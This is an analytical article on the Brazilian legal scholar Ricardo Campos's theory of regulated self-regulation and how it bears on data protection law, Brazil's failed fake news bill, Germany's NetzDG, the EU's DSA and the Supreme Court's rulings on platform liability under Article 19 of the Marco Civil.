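# Ricardo Campos on platform and AI regulation in Brazil

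## Ricardo Campos and his theory of regulated self-regulation

Ricardo Campos, who also publishes as Ricardo R. Campos and Ricardo Resende Campos, is a Brazilian legal scholar who works on data protection, public law and the regulation of digital services. He teaches at Goethe University Frankfurt, directs the Legal Grounds Institute, a think tank, and takes part in Brazilian debates over platforms and artificial intelligence. The central idea of his work is regulated self-regulation (in Portuguese, *autorregulação regulada*), in which the law sets public goals and provides for supervision, while companies or their associations write and apply the detailed rules. He favours it because, he argues, states no longer know enough about digital technology to regulate it alone.

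Campos earned his master's degree and doctorate at Frankfurt. According to his biography in *Infraestruturas de Computação em Nuvem e Soberania Digital*, the programme of a 2025 event on cloud computing, he often speaks at public hearings in Brazil's Congress and higher courts, coordinates digital law for the national bar association and its law school, and belongs to the commission of jurists for the reform of the Civil Code. He also works as a legal consultant and writes legal opinions. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Legal Ground Institute (External organisation)* describes his institute as a think tank on public policy, digital regulation and innovation. Neither that entry nor the biography names the institute's funders or Campos's clients, which are relevant to assessing a theory that gives companies a share in making their own rules.

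### From the nation-state to the platform

The theory grew out of Campos's doctoral dissertation, *Metamorphosen des globalen Rechts*, on how modern technologies and new means of communication have changed national and transnational law since the nineteenth century. The legal theorists Gunther Teubner and Thomas Vesting supervised it. In 2021 it won the Werner Pünder prize, which Goethe University Frankfurt lists at 10,000 euros, and in 2022 it won the European Award for Legal Theory from the European Academy of Legal Theory. Campos dates the Portuguese version, *Metamorfoses do Direito Global*, to 2022, while some Brazilian scholars date it to 2023.

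One of those scholars is Lauricio Pedrosa, a professor of civil law in Bahia, who summarises and attacks the book. His paper appears in the congress proceedings *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV* (Bezerra, Barreto Junior and colleagues, 2025). According to Pedrosa, the book starts from a question raised by Niklas Luhmann, the German sociologist who described modern society as a set of separate systems such as law, politics and the economy. Luhmann wondered whether law's central place in society was a European anomaly that would fade as a world society formed.

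This doubt rests on a distinction between normative and cognitive expectations. People keep a normative expectation even when events disappoint it. They don't drop the rule against theft, for example, because a thief has broken it. They revise a cognitive expectation when it fails, as an engineer changes a model when the bridge sways. Luhmann thought that world society ran mostly on cognitive expectations. Law, with its parliaments, constitutional courts and borders, relies mostly on normative ones.

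Teubner had already proposed that law can keep its role by growing outside the state, through private regimes that develop their own constitutions. Campos accepts neither position as it stands, arguing that both men missed how legal norms and the production of knowledge mix and change each other. He traces this interaction through history. From the middle of the nineteenth century, administrative unions, commissions and international conferences joined states in setting common standards across borders, and Campos calls the result a society of organisations. Platforms have since taken over much of that role. They steer conduct through data collection, network protocols and rules that software enforces automatically, and the threat of state sanctions matters less.

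Campos argues that law helped bring this about. His example is Section 230, the 1996 American provision that largely freed online services from liability for what their users post. It gave companies a protected space to experiment, and other legal systems adapted the model. He draws on this history to propose that the law "proceduralize" fundamental rights, which means organising procedures for finding solutions and producing knowledge instead of fixing every answer in advance. He also draws on it to propose moving some legal protection into the platforms, through digital arbitration tribunals that work with state courts.

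Pedrosa has a good reply to this, which is to ask what stops law from regulating the platform economy if it was strong enough to build it. Campos could answer that granting an immunity takes very little technical knowledge, whereas writing rules for a ranking algorithm takes a great deal. That may well be right, but his whole argument then depends on this claim about knowledge.

### The argument about knowledge

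Campos defends that claim in his chapter "A Necessary Cognitive Turn in Digital Constitutionalism", published in Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Schertel Mendes and Campos (2025), *Digital Constitutionalism*, a volume that grew out of a 2023 workshop in Frankfurt. He begins by arguing that digitalisation has widened the knowledge gap between the regulating state and private society, and that the firms that design the systems increasingly hold the knowledge regulators need. As an example, he cites a Washington Post report on a first meeting between Chinese officials and companies about regulating algorithms. According to the report, the officials showed little grasp of the technical details, and the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors and simplified language.

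The anecdote is weak evidence. Campos himself calls China the country with the most stringent rules in this area, with specific laws on recommendation algorithms and manipulated content, so ignorance at the first meeting evidently did not stop the state from legislating. The argument needs to show that this ignorance made the laws worse, and the anecdote doesn't show that. Still, it is hard to deny that a regulator that has never seen how a company trains or tests a model is at a disadvantage.

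A constitution that protects privacy does not specify which security standard suits a hospital's database, or how to test a credit-scoring model for discrimination. Someone has to produce that knowledge before a court or an agency can apply the principle. Campos draws on the German scholar Ino Augsberg, whose 2014 book *Informationsverwaltungsrecht* examines the cognitive side of administrative law, to criticize digital constitutionalism. This school of legal thought applies constitutional values, such as rights and limits on power, to digital technology and the companies that control it. Campos says its adherents extend the normative side of law into the digital world just as the cognitive side is becoming dominant.

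If the state lacks the knowledge and principles do not supply it, the law has to organise its production. To show how, Campos draws on a German debate from 2001, well before social media. He takes the basic structure of regulated self-regulation from the constitutional lawyer Andreas Voßkuhle. It combines public objectives with private bodies' knowledge of their sectors. On this account, it arose when society had grown too complex for traditional state regulation and private actors had taken over tasks that once belonged to the state. From Dieter Grimm, also a constitutional lawyer, Campos takes the view that regulated self-regulation is the most advanced form of proceduralization and that its success depends on cooperation between the state and those it regulates.

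A 2022 essay by Campos and Georges Abboud, which Campos quotes in the chapter, places proceduralization third in a series of models of law. In the oldest, named after the maxim *quod omnes tangit* (what touches everyone needs everyone's approval), law is made in a unified national political system. In the second, constitutional courts weigh abstract principles against one another. Proceduralization keeps both the central state and the principles but treats them as insufficient on their own, which is why Campos wants to supplement constitutional principles rather than discard them.

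Regulated self-regulation differs in practice from state command and voluntary codes in how it divides the work between public and private bodies. Under state command, public authorities write and enforce the detailed rules without the knowledge that firms have. Under a voluntary code, companies write the rules and decide whether they have followed them, which Campos says usually leads to inconsistent application and weak enforcement. Under regulated self-regulation, private bodies do the drafting or testing, and a public authority can accredit those bodies, check their work and intervene.

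### Two data protection laws

Campos tests the model on data protection. His European case is the certification system in Articles 42 and 43 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company can have an accredited outside body certify that its handling of personal data meets set criteria. National data protection authorities supervise the process, and regular reviews follow certification. In Campos's reading, the certifiers bring flexibility and knowledge of their sector, while the authorities supply the enforcement that a purely private seal lacks.

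Campos bases all of this on how the system is designed. He gives no count of certificates, no comparison between certified and uncertified firms, and no case in which an authority learned something new through certification. The last gap is the most serious because his theory is about knowledge. Certification is also an awkward example of self-regulation, because a company seeking a certificate shows that it meets a standard rather than writing one. Article 40 of the GDPR, under which industry associations draft codes of conduct and authorities approve them, comes closer to his definition, but his European case rests mainly on certification.

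The Brazilian case fits the definition better. Article 50 of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, allows companies that process personal data to draw up rules of good practice and governance, alone or through associations. The rules can cover a company's internal organisation, complaint handling, security and technical standards, staff training, internal monitoring and risk reduction. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, may then recognise and publish them.

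Citing the legal scholar T. M. Hahn, Campos reports that companies have written too few rules of their own because they do not know how the mechanism is supposed to work. The LGPD gives the ANPD wide discretion to recognise such rules but sets no criteria for recognition. Hahn also describes a mistrust of the whole mechanism, which has attracted little interest even among academics. Campos nonetheless considers that the LGPD has introduced regulated self-regulation satisfactorily. He does find a weakness in how the law treats seals and certificates, which serve only as a legal basis for sending data abroad. He proposes that the ANPD accredit certifying bodies, under its own regulation or after an amendment to the law, so that these bodies could audit companies impartially.

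On a charitable reading, the admission does little damage to Campos's theory. Brazil enacted the self-regulation and neglected the regulation, so the theory would predict poor results, and clear criteria would help. But to publish useful criteria, the ANPD must already know what good practice looks like in banking, health or advertising, which is the knowledge the scheme was meant to supply. The ANPD could probably solve this problem gradually, by starting with rough criteria and improving them as companies submit rules and it learns from them. Campos does not describe such a sequence. Until a fair number of companies submit rules, Article 50 shows that a legislature can enact the model but gives no evidence that the model produces knowledge.

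Companies may also have little incentive to write good rules under Article 50. A company that does so takes on costs and gives its regulator a standard to judge it by. In return it may get recognition, on terms that nobody has set out. Uncertainty about procedure is one reason not to write rules, but a company might well decline even under a clear procedure if the reward were small.

### Costs, labels and incentives

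Campos faces the same difficulty when he extends the model to artificial intelligence. He sorts the available instruments by how easily compliance can be checked. Labels, seals and certificates set a standard with criteria, and an audit usually checks whether a product meets them. Codes of conduct and ethics state principles, generally without measurable criteria or an audit. Both kinds of instrument aim to build trust among users. Labels can also make products easier to compare, and they show developers what an emerging standard requires.

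Campos acknowledges several drawbacks, most of which he takes from a 2022 report by D'Angelo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Ethical and legal criteria are hard to define for complex systems. Evaluation takes money and effort, which may keep small companies out. Protecting consumers conflicts with promoting innovation and competition. Too many schemes can confuse companies and consumers until people stop trusting any of them. Where competition is fierce, a firm may think that joining a voluntary scheme would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that have not joined.

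Campos answers doubts about legitimacy more fully than concerns about cost. He proposes transparent audits by independent third parties, which are a safeguard if someone pays for them and someone else checks the auditors. He also wants people from many disciplines and interests to help design the instruments, because he expects participants to accept rules they helped make. On cost, he says only that "innovative approaches" are essential and describes none, which gives a small company no help in deciding whether it can afford an audit.

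He also recommends fitting instruments to particular contexts and uses, rather than taking a universal approach that would soon go out of date. This is sensible for accuracy, since a hiring tool and a medical scanner fail in different ways, but it worsens the problem of too many labels. Ten schemes may each measure the right thing and still leave a buyer unable to tell which to believe. A public authority could reduce this confusion by accrediting only a few schemes or putting them all under one common mark. Campos's account of the GDPR suggests such a role, though he does not draw the connection.

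Campos looks to food and environmental seals for precedents. Environmental seals have helped countries harmonise their criteria and have cut administrative costs, but he grants that fast-changing technology, personal data and cross-border services make certification harder in the digital sector. He also cites the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, which proposed a voluntary quality label for low-risk systems. Providers that joined would have to meet EU-wide requirements. This would address lax standards among members, but not the conduct of companies that never join. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence, did not itself specify such a label. Campos adds that most of the labelling schemes proposed by other bodies still need to be developed and tested.

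Campos doesn't explain why a company would join if it expected to lose by doing so. A legislature could make certification a condition of selling to the state, reduce penalties for certified firms, or write stricter default rules for everyone else. Any of these would strengthen the public side of the arrangement. The chapter relies instead on trust, reputation and the appeal of flexibility, which are weakest as incentives for the companies whose conduct most needs to change.

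### Digital constitutionalism and its critics

The volume containing Campos's chapter also includes a defence of the school he criticises. In *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, Celeste (2025) describes digital constitutionalism as an ideology, in the neutral sense of a set of values, that adapts contemporary constitutionalism to digital society. He distinguishes it from "constitutionalisation", the process of putting those values into effect. He argues that digital technology has created a mismatch between constitutional norms and social problems. The "normative counteractions" that have followed include court decisions, statutes, civil-society charters of internet rights and even platforms' internal rules.

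Celeste sorts the objections to the school into three groups. Some critics find the concept unclear. He replies that the variety of definitions reflects a complicated phenomenon, and that the word "constitution" never had a single definition either. Others suspect companies of borrowing constitutional language as marketing. He largely agrees about the companies, but says that scholars use constitutionalism to measure how far a platform falls short. Traditionalists hold that constitutionalism belongs to the state and loses its meaning elsewhere. He thinks they are reviving an older dispute over whether constitutional ideas apply beyond the state at all.

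Campos's objection falls into none of these groups. He asks where the knowledge to apply constitutional ideas will come from, and he could ask this even if he accepted the concept, trusted the scholars who use it and allowed such ideas beyond the state. Celeste wants to translate constitutional values into norms that can meet digital challenges, but he does not discuss how the people doing this would learn enough to do it. Still, the two are closer than Campos's title suggests. Celeste already counts ordinary legislation and private rules among the means of constitutionalisation, so an approved industry code could be another. Campos concludes that regulated self-regulation fills a gap in digital constitutionalism, and so offers it as a way to complete the theory.

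Clara Iglesias Keller and Jane Reis Pereira make a different criticism, which also applies to Campos. In their chapter of the same volume, they argue that "digital constitutionalism" explains little because it covers too many different things, and that it can lend legitimacy to the private power it is supposed to limit. Their main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post on Facebook. Meta created the board, funds it through a trust and could dismantle it, even though commentators have compared it to a supreme court. The people subject to the rules have no meaningful part in making them. Keller and Pereira distinguish a promise by the powerful to limit themselves from a political community binding itself.

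Regulated self-regulation avoids part of this criticism. When a statute creates the arrangement, the company cannot abolish it, and a public authority can check whether the company complies. But Keller and Pereira extend their criticism to public regulation, using the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms, as their example. They call the DSA a milestone but warn, quoting the media scholar Natali Helberger, that building public values into powerful private companies can end up confirming those companies as the rulers of online speech. A law that invites the same companies to write the detailed rules runs that risk more directly than the DSA does. Campos cites an earlier article by Keller and Pereira for its doubts about the concept, but he then turns to his own point about knowledge and does not answer the objection about power.

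Pedrosa makes the point about power most forcefully. He argues that companies that profit from collecting data and shaping behaviour have interests opposed to those of the people whose data they collect, so giving them regulatory power legitimises abuse. This goes too far as a criticism of the 2025 chapter, because accreditation and outside audits are meant to address that conflict. The objection is stronger against the book's proposal to move legal protection into the platforms.

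His other charge, which he takes from the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, is "procedural fetishism", the habit of accepting a rule because the right procedure produced it, without asking larger questions about who holds power. Campos could reply that in his model the law sets the public goals before any procedure starts. This reply works for data protection, where the GDPR and the LGPD already contain substantive rights and duties. It is weaker where legislators still disagree about the goals, because companies that fill in the details may then be setting the goals as well.

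## The fake news bill compared with German and EU law

The fake news bill, PL 2630/2020, was a Brazilian proposal to regulate social networks and messaging services. Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced it, and the Senate passed it on 30 June 2020 by 44 votes to 32. The Chamber of Deputies debated it until 2024 but never passed it. One chapter of the Senate text, titled "regulated self-regulation", resembled part of Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which Campos had been trying to adapt for Brazil since 2018.

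### What the Senate passed

The Senate text dealt mostly with accounts, advertising and procedure, despite the bill's nickname. A working group of the Câmara dos Deputados summarised the text in its 2021 *Relatório do Grupo de Trabalho Aperfeiçoamento da Legislação Brasileira*. It banned inauthentic accounts and automated accounts not identified as such. Social networks had to publish quarterly transparency reports and label all advertising and paid promotion. Users could appeal when a company took down their posts or accounts. Messaging services had to limit forwarding and get people's consent before adding them to groups. Courts could fine a company up to 10% of its group's annual revenue in Brazil.

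Article 10, which required messaging services to keep records of mass forwarding, drew the most criticism. The law professor Ivar Hartmann told the working group that it would affect a tiny share of messages and that the records could be accessed only with a court order in a criminal case. Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar, objected that it meant mass data collection. The working group later dropped the requirement.

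The chapter on regulated self-regulation consisted of a single article, Article 30, which allowed but did not require social networks and messaging services to create a self-regulation institution. Any such institution would have to run a digital platform with rules and procedures for deciding on "informative measures", such as a label on a disputed post. It would also have to ensure that its analysts were independent and expert, offer an efficient complaints service, and set clear conditions for companies that wanted to join. An independent ombudsman would hear criticism of the institution and assess its work. The institution would also work with mobile phone companies to develop good practice for suspending accounts of doubtful authenticity.

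Under the bill's closing clauses, a new Council for Transparency and Responsibility on the Internet would certify the institution. The institution could send the council quarterly reports and would adopt resolutions to govern its own procedures. The bill also required the council to draft a code of conduct for the industry and submit it to Congress for approval. This fits Campos's theory rather badly, because a public council would have written the code and left the companies to handle labels and complaints.

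### The German procedure for doubtful cases

Germany had tried a voluntary code first. In 2015 the justice minister, Heiko Maas, set up a task force with Google, Facebook, Twitter and non-governmental organisations. *A definição de conteúdo ilegal nas regulações de plataformas digitais* (Napolitano, Leite and Ranzani, 2024) reports that the companies signed a code of conduct but did not keep to it, and that Twitter acted on only 1% of the complaints it received. In April 2017 Maas sent a bill to parliament, which passed it within months.

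The NetzDG applied to social networks with more than two million users in Germany and left out messaging services. It required the networks to act on complaints about content that the criminal code already prohibited. They had to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours and other illegal content generally within seven days. They also had to report every six months on the complaints they received, the content they removed and how long they took. Networks could be fined up to 50 million euros for systematic failures, but not for a single wrong decision.

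The seven-day limit had an exception for doubtful cases. Within those seven days, a network could pass a case to a self-regulation body recognised by the Federal Office of Justice, if the network agreed to accept the body's decision. To be recognised, a body needed independent and expert analysts, the capacity to decide within seven days, rules of procedure that allowed for review, and a complaints service. Several companies had to fund it, and it had to stay open to others. Article 30 of the Brazilian bill set several similar conditions but left out the deadline.

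A user might report a post that accuses a mayoral candidate of taking a bribe. The post may be criminal defamation if the accusation is false, but it is legitimate political speech if the accusation is true, and a moderator can't tell which by reading it. Under the NetzDG, the network could ask the author for a response and take longer than seven days to decide, because the post's legality depended on a disputed fact. Or it could send the case to the recognised body, carry out the ruling, and give both sides the reasons. The regulator was then unlikely to penalise the network over that post.

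Under the Senate's bill, the network's own moderators would have handled the complaint, with no statutory deadline. If they removed the post, its author could appeal to the company. If the network had joined a certified institution, that institution's rules would have guided its decision on whether to label the post. But Article 30 did not let the institution decide whether the post was lawful, and it gave the company no legal protection for following the institution's rules. To force the post's removal, the candidate would still have needed a court order under the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Unlike the German network, the Brazilian one would have had hardly any legal reason to use the outside body.

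Campos doubted that the German incentive worked. In an April 2018 interview for the magazine *IHU On-Line*, he said that the threat of a 50-million-euro fine led companies to delete borderline and even legal posts (Machado 2018). He said the self-regulation option had remained symbolic because deleting a post was safer than referring it. He gave no figures, and the networks had been working under the full complaints procedure for only about four months.

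Networks also had no body to refer cases to until January 2020, when the Federal Office of Justice recognised the first one, an industry association called the FSM. Campos was therefore right that the option existed only on paper, but the fact that networks did not use it in 2018 does not show that they preferred to delete. The long delay is some evidence for his view, since companies that wanted an outside body could have organised one sooner. A proper test would compare the number of doubtful complaints that networks received after 2020 with the number they sent to the FSM. In his recorded testimony to the Chamber in 2021, Campos recommended the German mechanism but did not offer such a comparison.

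### Campos's Brazilian version

By 2018, Campos and Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, had written their own draft law. Campos told Machado that it centred on stricter conditions for recognising a self-regulation authority that the networks would create. He argued that the draft carried no danger of censorship because it kept the Marco Civil's requirement of a court order for removal.

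On 5 November 2018 the two men's proposal went before the minister of science and technology, Gilberto Kassab, and members of the Superior Electoral Court. In an interview with Santos (2018) later that month, Campos said that they had liked its transparency duties, which would also help judges decide later cases. By then he had come to view the German law more favourably, and he told Santos that resistance to it had faded with experience and that it had proved to be good legislation.

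Campos said the draft was available in *Fake News e Regulação*, a collection of essays that he edited with two other lawyers. The third edition (Abboud, Nery Jr. and Campos, 2021) includes a chapter by Maranhão and Campos on the constitutional foundations of regulated self-regulation for Brazilian social networks, followed directly by a Portuguese version of the NetzDG. In another chapter, Abboud and Campos present regulated self-regulation as a model of proceduralized law. Two justices of the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court, also contributed. Dias Toffoli wrote the opening chapter, and Luís Roberto Barroso co-wrote the preface.

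Both the draft and the later Senate bill provided for a self-regulation body that companies would create and a public authority would approve. The draft could have influenced the bill, but the dates don't show that it did. Campos testified to the working group on 10 August 2021, more than a year after the Senate vote.

The interview with Santos also contains Campos's best argument for drawing on companies' knowledge, which concerns WhatsApp. Campos opposed breaking the app's encryption, which hides the content of messages from outsiders. He proposed that the company disclose patterns of sharing instead, because it knows which accounts send the most messages and whether a human runs them. The state cannot easily find this out, but its judges regularly decide whether a post defames a candidate, though far too slowly for social media. His theory therefore supports a duty to report on bots and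 mass messaging more strongly than it supports private rulings on individual posts. The reporting duty would still need limits to protect privacy. Totals for suspicious activity reveal much less about individuals than the forwarding records that Article 10 required, and Campos did not say in the interview how much detail he wanted.

### The fear of outsourced censorship

Two weeks after the Senate vote, the journalist and professor Eugênio Bucci warned that badly regulated self-regulation could lead to outsourced censorship. In *Enganos e desenganos na lei das ‘fake news’*, Bucci (2020) feared that the law would give inflated powers to companies such as Facebook and Google. He supported regulating abusive conduct, such as fraudulent accounts and clandestine mass messaging, without an official definition of truth.

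Others raised the objection with the working group. A representative of the credit bureaus' association said the bill shifted public responsibility onto private companies. Claudio Henrique Ribeiro da Silva, a law professor at Ouro Preto, thought formal procedures for removing content could legitimize abusive moderation. Pedro Vaca, special rapporteur for freedom of expression at the Organization of American States, advised against relying on self-regulation alone.

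Campos's testimony contains a partial reply. According to the Câmara dos Deputados report, he told deputies that private companies already manage everyone's freedom of expression on their platforms. He said European law therefore required platforms to offer a simple complaints procedure instead of leaving such decisions to the courts. He argued that this gave the platforms no extra power and differed from the American "good Samaritan" approach, which shields companies that remove content in good faith. He called the NetzDG's regulated self-regulation an interesting example to implement.

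Campos argues persuasively for complaint procedures, since a user whose post has been deleted is better off with an explanation and a review than with neither. But deadlines and fines can give companies a reason to delete posts, as he said in 2018. The court-order rule in his draft would reduce that pressure, though it would not stop a company from removing lawful posts under its own terms of use. Internal review is a weak remedy for those removals because the same company makes the final decision.

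Clara Iglesias Keller, a critic of platform power and digital constitutionalism, still told the working group that self-regulation mechanisms could be useful. She wanted the law to focus on transparency and on monitoring compliance with its duties, and to avoid regulating content directly.

### What the DSA changed

The EU's DSA provides for review outside the company. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. Germany repealed most of the NetzDG in May 2024, and the DSA does not include that law's fixed limits of 24 hours and seven days. Under the DSA, a network that removes the post about the bribe must give its author reasons. The author can complain to the network, take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, or sue. If the network leaves the post up, the person who reported it can challenge that decision too.

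Under the NetzDG, the company chose whether to refer a case to outside reviewers and then had to obey their ruling. The DSA gives that choice to the user, but the ruling does not bind the company. This partly addresses Bucci's fear, because a company can no longer keep a dispute away from outside reviewers.

The largest platforms also have duties that concern their systems as a whole. *Visões sobre a regulação de serviços digitais na União Europeia* (Silva, Grings and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers connected with Campos's institute, explains that these duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and the manipulation of behaviour. Independent auditors examine the platforms every year, and the European Commission supervises them and can fine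 them up to 6% of worldwide revenue. This part of the DSA is closer to Campos's theory than the NetzDG's panel for doubtful posts is, because the company has to use what it knows about its own system and outsiders then check the result.

Campos addressed these wider duties in a co-written chapter on systemic risks and the duty of care. It appeared in *O futuro da regulação de plataformas digitais* (Campos 2023), a collection he edited on the DSA and the EU's Digital Markets Act. In a separate 2023 comparison of the Brazilian bill with the DSA, he and his co-authors wrote that the DSA relies on EU and national law to define illegal content, whereas the version of the bill they examined did not mention illegality and seemed to let private companies define it. Napolitano and colleagues quote the passage and point out that the final version added a list to address this. Most of the list's categories,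 including hate speech, terrorism and attacks on democracy, closely matched German or EU law, while public health offences and incitement to suicide were Brazilian additions.

Campos's documented recommendations for Brazil are an internal complaints procedure and a recognised self-regulation body. His comparison also implies that public law should define what is illegal. The out-of-court bodies resemble the digital arbitration tribunals he proposes in *Metamorfoses do Direito Global*, though he did not mention them in his recorded testimony on the bill.

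### The Chamber's versions and the end of the bill

The Chamber's drafts moved closer to the DSA. By March 2022 the bill covered social networks, search engines and messaging services with more than 10 million registered users in Brazil. *10 pontos de atenção sobre o PL das Fake News (PL 2630/20)* (2022), by the Rio de Janeiro technology policy institute ITS Rio, describes detailed rules for notifying users and reviewing decisions. Companies would have had to report twice a year on the number, languages and qualifications of their moderators. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, business and civil society, would have issued guidelines for codes of conduct and validated the codes.

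That division of work fits Campos's theory better than the Senate's council did. But ITS Rio was uneasy about it because the committee could also demand that companies explain how and why they had removed content. The institute also objected that the draft extended parliamentary immunity to social media, which would discourage companies from moderating false claims by members of Congress.

The version under discussion in April 2023 went further. *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet* (Coutinho and Kira, 2023) lists external audits, security protocols and an independent regulator among its provisions. Penalties ranged from warnings to a ban on operating. The bill also made it a crime, punishable by one to three years in prison, to mass-distribute falsehoods that could compromise an election or cause physical harm. Days later the rapporteur, Orlando Silva, removed the independent regulator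 from the text, which weakened public oversight in any system of regulated self-regulation.

The bill had already stalled once, in April 2022, when a motion to fast-track it fell eight votes short. Support grew after rioters attacked government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023, and on 25 April the Chamber approved the fast track by 238 votes to 192. The Chamber was due to vote on the bill itself on 2 May, but Silva asked for a postponement and the vote never took place. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, announced a working group to start again, which in effect ended the bill.

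Natália de Macedo Couto, whose paper appears in Fachin and Saavedra (2025), *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias II*, attributes the bill's failure more to interest groups than to technical defects. She argues that a few large companies had much to lose and the means to campaign, while the benefits were spread thinly among users. Her sources are earlier research and press reports, which are better evidence of the companies' motive and opportunity than of their effect on particular votes. The journalists Scofield and Viana, in *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"*, also blame lobbying by technology companies.

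At the working group's hearings, the video platform Kwai asked for self-regulation, and the digital trade association camara-e.net asked deputies to consider codes of conduct. In November 2021 the same association asked them to exempt search engines, delete the penalties of suspension and exclusion, and drop the requirement that companies have a representative in Brazil. Businesses were willing to write their own rules but resisted several means of enforcing them. Campos's model needs both industry-written rules and enforcement, so a legislature that adopts it must be able to impose supervision on the companies whose cooperation it wants.

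## Platform liability, the Supreme Court and the Civil Code

After the fake news bill failed, Article 19 of the Marco Civil still determined when a platform was liable for harm from a user's post. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in June 2025 and refined its decision a year later. A Senate commission that included Campos had already proposed repealing Article 19, as part of a reform of the Civil Code that is still before the Senate.

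### The original court-order rule

Under Article 19, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. If someone defamed in a post complained, the platform could ignore the complaint without owing damages. This protected platforms more than a notice-and-takedown system does, because under that system a platform can become liable once it learns of the content.

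The rule had two exceptions. The first, as Massaro and Reis (2025) explain in *From Shield to Scrutiny*, was for intimate images published without consent, which Article 21 required platforms to remove once notified. The second was for copyright, which Article 19 left to separate legislation, according to *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, a summary from Stanford University's WILMap.

The stated purpose of Article 19, as quoted by the news site Itabira Online, is to secure freedom of expression and prevent censorship. The rule reduced the pressure on platforms to delete lawful posts. Legislators also wanted fewer lawsuits. One speaker at an STF public hearing in March 2023, recorded in ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023), recalled that unclear law before 2014 had encouraged frivolous suits by people hoping for money, alongside suits from people with real grievances.

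### What the Supreme Court decided in 2025

Two appeals about platform liability reached the STF in 2017. In one, a teacher had sued over an online community, and a court had ordered the platform to delete it and pay compensation. The platform argued that it owed nothing because it had deleted the community when the court told it to, according to the STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025). On 26 June 2025 the STF declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional by eight votes to three, holding that its general rule gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The justices then agreed on rules to apply until Congress passes a new law.

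The court-order rule still applies to crimes against honour, such as defamation, and to private communications, including email, closed video meetings and private messages. A platform may remove a defamatory post voluntarily. Otherwise, judges continue to decide disputes over whether an accusation is true.

For most other unlawful content, a platform can now be liable if it receives a notice and fails to act. The same applies to accounts reported as inauthentic.

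The court set a stricter rule for paid advertisements, boosted posts and material spread by bots or fake accounts. It presumed the platform liable for these, even without a notice, unless the platform could prove that it had acted diligently and promptly to take the content down. The stricter rule is easier to defend for advertisements, because a platform is paid for them and can check them before they run.

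A separate duty of care covers a closed list of grave content, including terrorism, attacks on democracy, incitement to suicide, child sexual abuse and human trafficking. A platform is liable for "systemic failure" if such content circulates widely because the platform has not taken adequate measures to prevent or remove it. An isolated post is not enough. Artigo 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation whose name is unrelated to the article, criticised the uncertainty of this rule and the presumption of liability for advertisements.

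The uncertainty about systemic failure matters for Campos's theory because a judge deciding whether a platform's measures were adequate must know what its systems can detect, how fast they work and how often they make mistakes, and the platform holds most of that information. The STF ordered platforms to set up notice systems, fair procedures and complaint channels, publish their moderation rules and report every year on notices and advertising. This partly resembles regulated self-regulation, since the court decided what the procedures must cover and left the companies to write them. But the ruling did not create a specialised authority to check the results.

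### The 2026 clarification

The STF decided thirteen requests for clarification on 17 June 2026, and its judgment became final the same day. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* reports that the court-order rule now expressly covers civil wrongs against honour as well as crimes, and that the court replaced the presumption of liability for advertisements with a rebuttable presumption of fault. A platform can therefore avoid liability for an advertisement by proving it was not at fault.

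The court also added a defence for doubtful cases. A platform that leaves content up after a notice is not liable if it made a diligent, qualified assessment and can show reasonable doubt about whether the content was unlawful. This reduces the pressure to delete that Campos worried about in the NetzDG. Unlike the NetzDG, however, it does not provide an outside body, so the company makes the first decision and defends it later in court. Companies therefore have a reason to record how they decided.

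The court did not set deadlines for removal or detailed requirements for a valid notice. It recognised that the executive branch may regulate and supervise platforms' compliance, within constitutional limits. The government had recently issued two decrees on the subject, numbers 12,975 and 12,976 of 2026. A public supervisor would meet more of the requirements of Campos's model, but one appointed by the government would need enough independence to resist political pressure over what people may post.

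The new rules apply from 5 August 2025, with exceptions including older content still online after that date. Platforms had 60 days from 18 June 2026 to put the duty of care into practice.

### Campos's view of Article 19

Campos criticized the old rule at a Senate hearing on 16 October 2025, four months after the ruling. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), he called the rule a Brazilian "pet dinosaur" and asked what ordinary citizen would go to court to get a post removed. He said people would rather accept the harm and take an antidepressant or turn to religion.

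He is surely right that many people would not sue, because a lawsuit takes time and money and the post can keep spreading in the meantime. But he gave no figures, and the lawsuits recalled at the STF's hearing show that some people did.

His position seems to have changed, however. In 2018 he cited the same court-order requirement as his draft law's protection against censorship. He may have kept it as a political compromise or changed his mind later, but he did not explain the apparent change to the senators. If the requirement protected speech in 2018, a proposal to drop it needs another safeguard.

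*Models of Legal Liability for Social Networks* (Farinho and Campos, 2022) compares German and Portuguese approaches. The chapter appeared in a volume edited by Carlos Blanco de Morais, STF justice Gilmar Mendes and Thomas Vesting, one of Campos's doctoral supervisors. Because it covers European law, it is background to his view of the Brazilian rule but does not set out that view.

Campos wanted the legislature to write the replacement. At the hearing, Senator Carlos Portinho complained that the STF had been "kidnapping" the functions of Congress. Campos replied that the proposed digital law book could improve dialogue between the branches of government and even ease the diplomatic dispute over Article 19, but he did not say that the court had been wrong to act.

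### The digital law book

The Senate appointed Campos to the commission of jurists on 25 August 2023, according to Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas Responsável pela Revisão e Atualização do Código Civil*. The lawyer Laura Porto was rapporteur for the digital law book, a new part of the Civil Code. Campos told senators that his job had been to bring the best international practice to each chapter. The text is therefore a collective work, though he defended all of it.

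He said the drafters had simplified German and European law on platform liability, keeping perhaps 3% to 5% of it. He called the result a middle way that would give technology companies legal certainty and come close to what they would accept. He said it might also prevent a later law that censored speech or imposed unreasonable liability.

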